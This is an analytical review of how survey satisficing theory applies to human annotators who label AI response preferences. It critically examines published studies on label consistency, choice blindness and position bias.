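Lack of personal interest in the topic is the explanation with the least support. Krosnick and Schuman found in 1988 that option order had no more influence on people who considered an issue unimportant than on those who cared about it. In *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*, Anson (2024) asked 3,600 Americans three questions that were either non-political, political and factual, or political and emotionally charged. A later question had a long preamble that ended with an instruction to select "Other" and type "attentive". The charged questions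 raised the failure rate on this check by about 3.4 percentage points compared with the non-political ones, but had no significant effect on uniform answering. Anson expected the effects to be strongest among people with little interest in politics, but found hardly any sign of this. Developers may therefore not get more careful labels by matching annotators to topics they care about.

### Having an opinion and not consulting it

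A satisficer may have a view on railways but answer without bothering to consult it. This is a different problem from a non-attitude, where the person has no view at all, although the two can produce identical data.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. Of these, 400 answer carefully, with 240 saying yes and 160 saying no. The other 600 choose at random and split evenly, so the poll reports 54% in favour. If those 600 have no opinion, the best summary is that 60% of the people with a view say yes. But if they are satisficers, and 480 of them would have said yes after some thought, true support is 72%.

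People with no opinion need more information or a way to say they have no opinion. Satisficers need an easier question, a shorter questionnaire or a better reason to take care. Offering "don't know" might not distinguish the two groups, because satisficers can use it as another shortcut. If all 600 chose "don't know", the poll would show 60% support whether they lacked an opinion or were satisficing.

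Getting people to make more effort is a better test. If the 600 are satisficers, paying them to think should move support towards 72%, but if they have no opinion and keep guessing, it should stay near 54%. The test isn't perfect, because someone with no opinion might form one when given a reason to think. Zaller and Feldman would expect this, since they think people make up most answers on the spot. A developer who only wants considered judgments may not care whether the annotator had the preference beforehand.

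Paying people may also help less than the theory implies. Krosnick wrote as if people decide to save effort, but Roberts and colleagues point to research on judgment in which many mental shortcuts are automatic. People who don't notice they are taking a shortcut may keep taking it however much they are paid.

People can answer consistently without thinking carefully. Someone who rates everything 4 out of 5 will give exactly the same answers when asked again, while someone who picks at random will often change theirs. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, a study of university students and paid online respondents, reports that satisficing can also make answers to different questions on the same subject agree more closely with one another.

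### What the theory predicts for annotators

Much annotation work probably encourages satisficing. Comparing two long answers to a technical question is hard, few annotators are experts in everything they label, and payment by the task rewards speed. At a dollar per comparison, an annotator who spends three minutes on each earns $20 an hour, while one who spends a minute earns $60.

On the other hand, careless annotators risk losing the work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of crowd workers over long periods, found that only a small portion of long-term workers satisficed. It also cites earlier research in which workers who thought a task took too long for its pay either quit or did worse work. If careless workers tend to leave, a study of the workers who stay will make annotators in general look more careful than they are.

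*Cascading Biases* (2022) tested whether difficulty and fatigue led annotators to take shortcuts when writing questions about passages of text. Signs of shortcuts, such as spending little time on an item, were not significantly correlated with the length of the passage or the number of items an annotator had already completed. This counts against the theory, though length may again be a poor measure of difficulty, and practice could have offset fatigue.

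Researchers on more recent projects have asked annotators about their experience. All 11 who answered a survey for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI systems that judge text, said they enjoyed the work, although 55% found it repetitive. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators evaluated stories, and four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their annotations and two said "maybe". Groups this small can't show how people behave in a large commercial project, and annotators may not notice their own shortcuts.

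If satisficing theory applies to preference labelling, several things should follow:

- Annotators should take more shortcuts on harder comparisons. Inconsistent labels alone wouldn't show this, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts them when two responses are close in quality. Shortcuts should also tilt the labels towards whatever is easiest to choose, such as the first response or the longer one.
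- Expertise should make the most difference on difficult items and when motivation is low, because the theory multiplies the three conditions.
- Shortcuts should become more common late in a session, unless practice makes the task easier.
- Annotators who rate responses one at a time should give many of them the same score. A forced choice between two responses rules this out, so satisficers would have to use a different shortcut.
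- Test items with obvious answers should catch annotators who don't read the responses, but miss those who read just carefully enough to pass.
- Paying annotators to spend longer should change more labels where they have preferences they weren't consulting than where they have none.

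## How often do annotators choose without a stable preference?

Converse looked for missing opinions by asking people the same question again. The same check would work on annotators, but most public datasets don't allow it because the same person rarely judges the same response twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where someone did. They state flatly in the paper's abstract that annotators' responses often do not reflect genuine preferences. In the abstract on the ICML conference website, they write only that the assumption that they do "warrants systematic examination", which is about as much as their data support.

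### Four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types. Non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the annotator values, and constructed preferences, which carry some, are both familiar from survey research. Measurement artifacts come from a fault in the task or in how the annotator did it, such as misreading the scale. Genuine preferences reflect the annotator's own values or tastes, though they may be "uncrystallized", or not yet settled. The sorting is meant to help developers treat the types differently. They would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people are constructing their preferences, and train on the genuine ones.

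To identify the types, they propose changing something that shouldn't affect a genuine preference and checking whether the answer changes too. When only time has passed, the consistency of annotator a is

Temp(a) = (1 / |X|) × Σ 1[r(x, c1) = r(x, c2)]

Here X is the set of items the annotator judged twice, and r(x, c1) and r(x, c2) are the two answers to item x. The bracket equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, so an annotator who repeats 16 of 20 answers gets 0.8. With scores out of 100, answers within, say, 15 points of each other can count as a match. The same formula measures consistency when the wording changes or when the two responses appear in the opposite order. For different items that involve the same value, the measure is the correlation between the annotator's answers.

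In this scheme, answers that change over time point to non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording point to constructed preferences. Answers that change with the order of presentation suggest satisficing. If someone's answers to related items conflict, they may have no position or an unsettled one. None of these checks would catch an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, because her answers would be consistent.

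The scheme also assumes that anyone with a genuine preference will give the same answer nearly every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator whose preference never changes would repeat their answer only about 70% of the time when the two responses' scores differ by 1.5.

### Forty-four repeats in PRISM

One of the two datasets came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). People typed an opening prompt, received answers from up to four models, and scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

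Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had scored answers to two prompts with nearly the same meaning. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by 15 points or more. They call all 136 inconsistent, but according to their appendix, the two answers had the same text in only 65. In the other 71, the answers differed, so different scores need not be inconsistent. When they also required the same model to have written both answers, 44 exact repeats remained.

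They classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. They classed the Kanye West case as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

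The 57% describes only the 44 exact repeats whose scores were at least 15 points apart, not PRISM labels in general. The paper doesn't say how many exact repeats had closer scores. The 683 pairs could contain as few as 44 exact repeats, or as many as 591 if all 547 pairs with similar scores were exact repeats too. Even if every classification is right, non-attitudes could therefore make up anything from 4% to 57% of exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate a base rate.

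The classifications are also open to question, because they depended largely on content. The researchers considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that kind of exchange, and if not, they generally called the case a non-attitude. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges this way, along with seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, contested values or a writing task. The coding rules alone would have produced much of this pattern, which the researchers treat as evidence that the types are meaningful. The scores hardly distinguish the types, since the average gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences.

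The pattern also fits poorly with their claim that these failures are common in the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment, because the non-attitudes were, by their own classification, about greetings and facts.

Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. From the second turn of a conversation onwards, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model, which could be identical. One annotator gave 100 and 50 to the same reply, which said the model was glad to have helped with "better investing your money". Two separate conversations are unlikely to have produced such a specific exchange word for word, so the annotator probably saw both copies at once. If so, a slider left in the middle is a simpler explanation for the 50 than a missing preference. This doubt applies less to "Hello", which people might well type in several conversations. But an opening greeting got up to four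 replies at once, and the score for one may have depended on how the others looked.

### The typical annotator

Ghafouri and colleagues report a "median per-annotator rate" of 56.4% alongside the 19.9%. They conclude that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar pairs he or she rated. The two percentages almost certainly come from different sets of pairs, so this conclusion is less alarming than it seems.

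An appendix on robustness lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them differed by 15 points or more. In this wider pool, 1,388 of 1,396 annotators had at least one inconsistency, which would be impossible with only 136 inconsistent pairs. According to the appendix, earlier drafts gave the share of PRISM annotators with at least one inconsistency as 26.55%. If that figure describes the 683 pairs, most annotators had no inconsistencies, so the median inconsistency rate per annotator for those pairs is zero.

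The appendix doesn't describe the additional pairs, but they are probably mostly pairs in which different models answered the same opening prompt. The totals that Kirk and colleagues report for PRISM imply about 42,000 such pairs. If these make up most of the larger pool, the 56.4% means that people usually gave noticeably different scores to different answers, which isn't inconsistent.

The average gap of 23.7 points in the same table probably also comes from the larger pool. The 683 pairs could average 23.7 only if the 136 inconsistent ones differed by nearly 60 points on average, but the 44 exact repeats among them differ by only 35.

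### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

The other dataset is PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings are not preference labels, because people rated prompts rather than responses, but they can still help show whether people's judgments of harm depend on wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that ratings of similar prompts differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). These cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, and about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected. Such differences may be part of the dataset's design, since Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most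 two for the final set.

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. On these, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. But people rated the first request higher on average, at 79.6 compared with 64.7. If they had been answering at random, the averages would have been about equal. Perhaps some took the second request for an engineering question. On a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of people gave two ratings within 15 points of each other.

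Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for each annotator, which is the variance of the person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance of same-sized sets drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means the theme made no difference. Most annotators averaged below 1, so their ratings depended somewhat on the theme. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, which suggests that a developer couldn't avoid inconsistent annotators by recruiting different kinds of people. But a careful annotator can also have a high ratio, because prompts on the same theme should get very different ratings if the dataset was built to range from mild to severe.

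### Choices swapped behind people's backs

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators' preferences by altering their choices and checking whether they objected. The method comes from psychological research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been changed. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had picked a face they had rejected.

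Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a crowdwork platform. Each saw 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, and picked the better response in each pair. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. Of the 200 swaps, people objected to 18, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

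This result doesn't show that the other 91% of choices had no preference behind them. People chose before the swap, and to notice it, they had to remember the wording of a text they had read once, next to another text on the same subject. The page showed only one response, with no "A" or "B" to help them remember. Someone could have picked a response for a good reason and still not recognized that the next page showed a different one.

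The written explanations suggest this happened often. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation described the response the person had originally chosen, although the other one was on the screen. One person wrote, "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true only of the original choice. Another 71 were too vague to match to either response ("Good response. I like it"), and only 42 described the swapped-in text.

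Some people noticed the swaps without objecting, as nine who had let every swap pass described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a developer, because an annotator who notices but says nothing leaves the same corrupted label in the data as one who doesn't notice. In ordinary labelling, however, nobody swaps the choice, so the data contains the label the annotator clicked.

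The experiment is better evidence about explanations. In 42 cases, people praised features of a response they had just rejected, so a sensible reason given after a choice doesn't prove that the annotator chose for that reason. They may still have had a weak preference, because a response that narrowly loses usually has some merits too. A direct test of stability would show people the same pair again, which Wu lists as future work.

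### Showing people the same pair again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their choices. People compared two AI answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on stored details about them. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%).

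When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases (74%). For "slightly better", it was 17 of 29 (59%). Stronger preferences should be more stable, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. They failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" choices even though they had more reason than most annotators to hold a preference. The questions were their own, and the researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially.

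In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, with two people labelling each pair. They scored each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses or said they had no preference. Their choices matched those implied by their own scores 60% of the time.

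In most of the mismatches, a person expressed a preference in one format and none in the other. The change of format explains some of these, since an annotator might rate two responses 4 out of 5 and still prefer one when comparing them directly. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either response, the match rises to 88%, so people contradicted themselves outright on only 12% of pairs. Random answers with the same overall share for each option would have produced outright contradictions on about 32%.

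### Coin flips or close calls

Suppose annotators choose twice between the same two responses, with no ties allowed, and 80% of their choices are the same both times. One explanation, following Converse's black-and-white model, is that 60% of the annotators have a firm preference and the other 40% flip a coin each time, so 20% of all the answers change. Another, closer to his critics' view, is that the choice is close and every annotator picks the better response 89% of the time. The chance of the same answer twice is then 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%.

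These explanations have different consequences for a developer. Under the first, 40% of the annotators contribute only noise, whereas under the second, every annotator has a preference that a few more labels per pair would reliably reveal.

The retest rate sets an upper limit on how many annotators choose at random. Such annotators repeat their answer half the time, so their share can be at most twice the share of answers that changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 32% of answers changed, so the limit is 64%, ignoring ties and the small sample. But the same result would occur if no one chose at random and everyone had an 80% chance of picking the answer they preferred. The limit also doesn't count annotators who have no preference but follow a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer response.

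Converse's third-round test can separate the two explanations if annotators tend to favor the same response, for instance because response A is more accurate. Take the annotators who changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If they were choosing at random, half of them will choose A in the third round. That share rises to 89% if they prefer A and chose B once by mistake.

| Out of 1,000 annotators | 600 always choose A, 400 flip coins | All choose A 89% of the time |
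|---|---|---|
| Same answer in rounds one and two | 800 | 800 |
| Same answer in all three rounds | 700 | 700 |
| Changed between rounds one and two | 200 | 200 |
| Of those 200, choose A in round three | 100 | 177 |

The number who chose A in the first round would also differ between these two groups, at 800 and 887, but that comparison is unreliable because some people with firm views might prefer B, which would lower the 800. The third-round test would still work in that case, because only coin-flippers change their answers.

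The test fails if half of the close-call group lean towards A and half towards B. This is why Converse's three interviews couldn't settle the question for political issues that divided the public. An uneven split weakens the test less. If 80% lean towards A and 20% towards B, about 73% of those who changed will choose A. Annotators are more likely to lean the same way when the responses differ in accuracy than when they differ in tone or politics.

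A developer could combine many pairs instead of giving one pair to a thousand annotators, and count how often annotators who had changed their answer later chose the response most others preferred. In 30 such cases, she would expect about 15 majority choices if annotators were flipping coins and about 27 if they were making close calls. The rounds would have to be far enough apart for people to forget their earlier answers. A result near 27 would rule out coin-flipping as the main explanation, but it wouldn't prove that people had judged the content, because they might all be drawn to the same surface cue.

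### With six or more repeats

Repeating the question enough times distinguishes the two explanations even if annotators lean in different directions. After six rounds, 61% of the group with coin-flippers would have given the same answer every time, compared with 49% of the close-call group.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions, so each person answered each of those six questions six to ten times. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question.

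Keswani and colleagues did not compare the coin-flip and close-call explanations directly, but some of their results help distinguish them. The same people were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient than when the features split four to four. People who guessed throughout would have been equally inconsistent in both cases, so there can't have been many of them. People who took longer to answer also changed their answers slightly more often, the opposite of what one would expect if carelessness were the main cause of inconsistency.

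People may still have had a view in the easy cases and guessed in the hard ones. Some may also have changed their minds. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they were forming a view. Neither explanation in the table accounts for such changes. The 404 participants were also probably more diligent than most, since over 800 others passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions.

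### Agreement between annotators

Developers measure agreement between annotators more often than one annotator's consistency over time, because it is easier to have two people label a pair than to bring one person back to label it again. The available figures show only modest agreement.

| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person, three days apart | 68% |
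| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Same person, choices against own scores | 60% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two people | 59% |
| *ReFigBench* | Two people | 59% |
| Wu | New annotators against the dataset's existing labels | 56% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Dsouza and Kovatchev offered three answers, so chance agreement would be about 36% in their study, compared with 50% when there are only two. Different people also contradicted each other outright on 19% of pairs, whereas people who answered in both formats contradicted themselves on 12%. People therefore agree with themselves somewhat better than the strict figures of 60% and 59% suggest.

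*ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. Its 59% agreement rate comes from 154 pairs that more than one person labelled. If each pair has a better version, everyone might pick it 71% of the time, or 43% of people might always pick it while the other 57% choose at random. More pairs wouldn't show which is true, because agreement between annotators depends only on how often they pick the better version on average.

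The benchmark's automated judge matched people's choices about half the time when it scored the two versions within two points of each other, but 87% of the time when the gap was more than ten points. If 57% of people flipped a coin on every pair, even a perfect judge could match only about 71% of their choices. By the same arithmetic, the 87% match rate implies that at most 26% were flipping coins on pairs with a wide gap. On the close pairs, people may have been guessing or may have had weak preferences, and the data don't show which.

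Data on how annotators read also suggest that they disagree more when the choice is hard. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people label each of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with the text blurred until they revealed it with the mouse. People reread part of the text in about half the trials, most often the response they went on to choose. Agreement tended to be higher when people reread, and lower when they read for longer or moved more between the prompt and the two responses. If disagreement came mainly from rushing, longer reading times should have gone with higher agreement. But some pairs may have been harder to understand, which would slow people down and make them disagree even if the choice was not close.

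Dsouza and Kovatchev argue instead that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the pair, because few of the pairs that divided annotators in one format also divided them in the other. But with only two people labeling each pair, strong disagreement depends partly on who happened to label it, and this alone would make the overlap between formats look small.

They also found no evidence that choices produce better data than scores. The image study *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), however, found a modest advantage for choices. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached 0.37 when choosing between two images and 0.31 when the researchers inferred the choice from their separate ratings. All five annotators made the same choice on 42% of the pairs. Five people choosing at random between two images would all agree about 6% of the time, or less if they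 could also call a tie, as these annotators could. So the annotators shared some preferences about beauty, even if some of them had no preference on some pairs.

Averages over many labels can be far more stable than the labels themselves. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare different ways of placing advertisements in a chatbot's answers. It repeatedly split the labels at random into two halves and calculated the overall preferences in each. The preferences from the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. This stability is useful to a developer who only wants to know which placement people like best on average. But as with averages of survey answers, we can learn little from it about how many of those people had a preference.

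## Does it matter which response is shown first?

An annotator who has no preference between two responses still has to pick one, and may choose based on position on the screen. Survey researchers test for this by reversing the order of the options for part of a sample. They call it a primacy effect if an option is chosen more often when shown first, and a recency effect if it is chosen more often when shown last.

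### Reading a list and hearing one

Krosnick and Alwin argued that the direction of the effect depends on whether people read the options or hear them. In their account, reading produces primacy, a bias toward the options listed first. Readers usually start at the top and judge later options against the first few. They also give the early options the most thought, because by the bottom of the list they are tired and still thinking about what came earlier. More thought usually means more support, since people tend to look for reasons to choose the option they are considering. Satisficers also stop at the first acceptable option.

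When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts the respondent's thinking about the previous one. The respondent has time to think only after the last option, which is also the freshest in short-term memory. At least in short lists, this makes respondents more likely to choose the last option, which is called a recency effect. In a long spoken list, people also remember the first few items well, so options at both ends can be chosen more often.

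Their experiment with the reversed list of 13 qualities in a child tested the first prediction, because people read the list on a card. Interviewers gave 905 people the standard order and 446 the reverse order, and each person picked three qualities.

| Quality | Place on the card (standard, reversed) | Chosen in standard order | Chosen in reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st, 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% |
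| Honest | 3rd, 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Sound judgment | 5th, 9th | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Considerate | 11th, 3rd | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Good student | 13th, 1st | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Good manners fell from fifth most popular to eleventh when it moved to the bottom of the list. Honesty was the most popular in both orders, but the size of its lead depended on its position. The survey had not assigned the two orders purely at random, and the people who got the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin thought this had probably made the effect look smaller than it was, since order affected better-educated people less.

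The same people then chose the three least important qualities from the ten that remained, and order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin attribute this to the list being shorter and to people having already read it. A pair of responses is an even shorter list, which is one reason to expect smaller order effects in labelling.

### Two options over the telephone

The best evidence on questions with only two options comes from Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*. They analysed 548 experiments that Gallup ran in telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000, with an average of 853 people per experiment. In each one, about half the people heard the options in one order and the rest heard the reverse.

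Recency was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments and primacy in only 1.8%. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points by coming last. If opinion was evenly divided, about 51% would choose it when it came last and 49% when it came first. Most experiments therefore showed little or no effect, but the significant effects nearly always went in the direction the theory predicts for spoken questions.

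The conditions that strengthened the effect also fit the theory fairly well:

- **Difficult wording.** Holbrook and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 1 on the number of sentences, the length of the sentences and the length of the words. An increase of 0.1 in this score went with 1.8 more points of recency. The increase was 2.8 points among people who had not finished high school and only 0.1 among those with some college education.
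- **Long options.** Recency was about 1.9 points stronger when each option was a full sentence than when it was a single word.
- **Less education.** The average effect was 2.9 points for people without a high school diploma, 2.6 for those with one and 0.6 for those who had been to college.
- **Many earlier questions.** Each earlier question added about 0.03 points, or 1.5 points after 50 questions. The relationship disappeared when the researchers looked only at questions with 20 or fewer before them.

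Question difficulty increased recency more among less educated people, as Krosnick's theory had predicted. The theory also predicted stronger effects in older people, whose working memory is weaker, but people over 65 showed about the same amount of recency as everyone else. Gallup had randomized the order of the options but not the difficulty of the questions, and nearly half of the questions were about elections, candidates or the scandals around President Clinton. The differences between hard and easy questions could therefore partly reflect their subjects.

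The recency effect was weaker when a question seemed complete before the options came. After hearing "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?", people can start forming a view before the interviewer asks whether he is trustworthy or dangerous. In a separate set of 71 recorded interviews, interviewers paused an average of 0.38 seconds before giving the options in such questions, versus 0.32 seconds between the two options in another type of question. The difference is tiny and only marginally significant, so it only weakly supports this explanation.

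### Four identical pairs of stockings

The options in these surveys differed, so most people had some basis for choosing. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced their decisions. In one of their studies, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row.

PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, an effect the researchers discovered by accident. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, nobody mentioned position. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people gave all sorts of other reasons, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had influenced them.

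A developer who asks annotators to justify their labels would therefore probably not find out that the order of the responses had determined some of them. Wu's experiment with swapped responses also suggests this, because some people praised the response they had just rejected.

The stockings were in plain view, like the qualities on the card, but people favoured the last pair. Perhaps they examined one pair at a time, so the last was freshest in their minds. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several other studies in which people instead favoured the middle item, when choosing among things such as highlighter pens, chairs and chewing gum. Position can clearly decide a choice when nothing else can, but we can't tell from these studies which position people will favour in a new setting.

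### Long responses on a screen

Satisficing theory doesn't give a single prediction about which of two long responses annotators will favour when the two are shown side by side. Annotators working in English probably start with the one on the left. Those who find it acceptable and only glance at the other should favour the left. Those who read each only once are more like telephone respondents and may favour the right, because it is fresher in their memory. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, people reread part of the text in only about half of the trials.

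If the responses are stacked, the annotator may have to scroll to reach the second. This makes comparing them more work, so primacy should be stronger. If they appear one after the other and the first disappears, recency is more likely. If the first stays on the screen while the second loads, the annotator has several seconds to form an opinion of it, far longer than a Gallup interviewer's pause.

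Annotators also know the question before they start reading, because they have answered it many times. They can judge the first response as they read it, as people could with the question about Clinton, and this should weaken recency. But the length of AI responses should strengthen any order effect. Responses in one recent dataset average about 1,700 characters, while the longest options in Holbrook's experiments were sentences.

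### Measurements from people judging AI output

Few researchers have published measurements of position bias in people who compare AI responses. The clearest come from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a code editor add-on that shows programmers two AI completions of the code they are writing, stacked in random order. The programmer presses Tab to accept the upper one or Shift-Tab to accept the lower one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 users accepted a completion 11,604 times, and they chose the upper one 86% of the time.

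With random order, the better completion should be on top about half the time. If some users took the upper completion regardless of its content and the others had no bias, the first group must have cast 72% of the votes. The other 28% would split evenly, 14% for each position.

Tab is easier to press than Shift-Tab, and conventional tools have taught programmers to accept suggestions with it. Chi and colleagues argue that the choice was not automatic, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the upper completion. But six seconds may be enough to read one completion and accept it without looking at the other. Users who chose the lower completion took nine seconds, and longer when the two were similar. Similarity didn't slow those who chose the upper one, which suggests that many of them had not compared the two.

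Some programmers may also think the top suggestion is the best. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of how programmers used an earlier tool, describes one participant who believed the tool had ranked its suggestions and another who examined the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. A programmer who favors the top suggestion because they think it is ranked first is not being lazy, though the order in Copilot Arena carried no information.

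The figure for paid annotators is probably far lower than 86%, because their job is to compare the responses. A programmer at work wants usable code and has no reason to read a second version if the first one will do.

Figures from paid annotation are much closer to even. In the NVIDIA dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, and the rest averaged out to no preference. Most of the difference came from slight preferences, where Response 2 led by 18.5% to 14.8%, as one would expect if position mainly decides close calls. But NVIDIA's researchers warn that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The helpfulness scores favoured Response 2 by a similar amount, which fits that explanation, but the same annotators gave those scores just before choosing, with both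 responses in view, so position could have affected the scores too.

Its successor is more than four times as large. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report an average preference of −0.003 over 40,476 samples, on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). They describe this as low position bias. However, the average combines subsets that lean in opposite directions:

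| Subset | Samples | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | +0.030 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | +0.023 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | +0.042 |

The lean towards Response 1 in the code subset is small, but it is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Code also had the longest responses, and satisficing theory predicts that people rely more on position when responses are harder to compare. However, as the researchers acknowledge, uneven placement of the models could again explain the lean.

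Both datasets probably understate how often individual annotators chose by position. Each task had three to five annotators, and NVIDIA kept only the three labels that agreed best, which would often have excluded the label of an annotator who always chose Response 1. The average could also be near zero even if some annotators always chose the first response and others always chose the second.

Public voting sites could provide better evidence, because they collect large numbers of votes. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), described a ranking model in which each vote records which AI model was on the left and whether it won. Those records are enough to calculate how often the left one wins, but the operators don't appear to have published the figure. *PRIMEAPE* found that AI judges also favour the response shown first, but a language model's bias is no evidence of how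 people read.

Researchers who reuse the votes sometimes discard the record of which side each response appeared on. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined votes from Arena with PRISM and another dataset and randomly relabelled the responses in each pair as A and B. This was sensible for studying AI judges, but it made the relabelled data useless for testing whether people had favoured one side. Even if every annotator had always clicked on the left, their choices would split about evenly between A and B.

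### What swapping sides can and can't do

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B. Ten always choose the response on the left, and 70% of the other 90 prefer A. The developer runs the comparison once with A on the left and once with A on the right.

| Votes for A | A on the left | A on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 who always take the left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 90 who judge the responses | 63 | 63 | 63 |
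| Total out of 100 | 73 | 63 | 68 |

Averaging the two rounds removes the tilt, since neither response benefits from its position, but the result is still diluted. A gets 68% of the votes instead of the 70% it got among annotators who judged the responses, because the other ten annotators contribute five votes to each response. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.75.

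Developers seldom show every annotator the same pair in both orders. More often they randomize the sides for each comparison, which also balances out position effects over many labels. The reward model's training data doesn't include which side a response was on, so the labels of an annotator who always picks the left response can't be distinguished from those of someone who answers at random, like the respondents Converse described.

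A won 73% of the votes when it was shown on the left and 63% when it was shown on the right. The difference, 10 percentage points, is the share of people who always chose the left. The 63 votes A won on the right all came from the 90 people who judged the responses, so 63/90, or 70%, of those people chose A.

If another 4% always took the right, the difference would be only six points. The measurement therefore gives only the difference between the two habits, and the total share of people with either habit could be larger. Each person's record can help tell the two habits apart. Someone who chose randomly and independently of position would take the left 20 times out of 20 only about once in a million.

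Another way to remove the dilution is to discard every vote for the favoured side. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) did this with Copilot Arena's data, keeping only the cases in which the user had accepted the second completion, because people may accept the first without really looking at the second. In the example above, discarding the votes for the response on the left leaves 63 for A and 27 for B, which again gives 70% for A.

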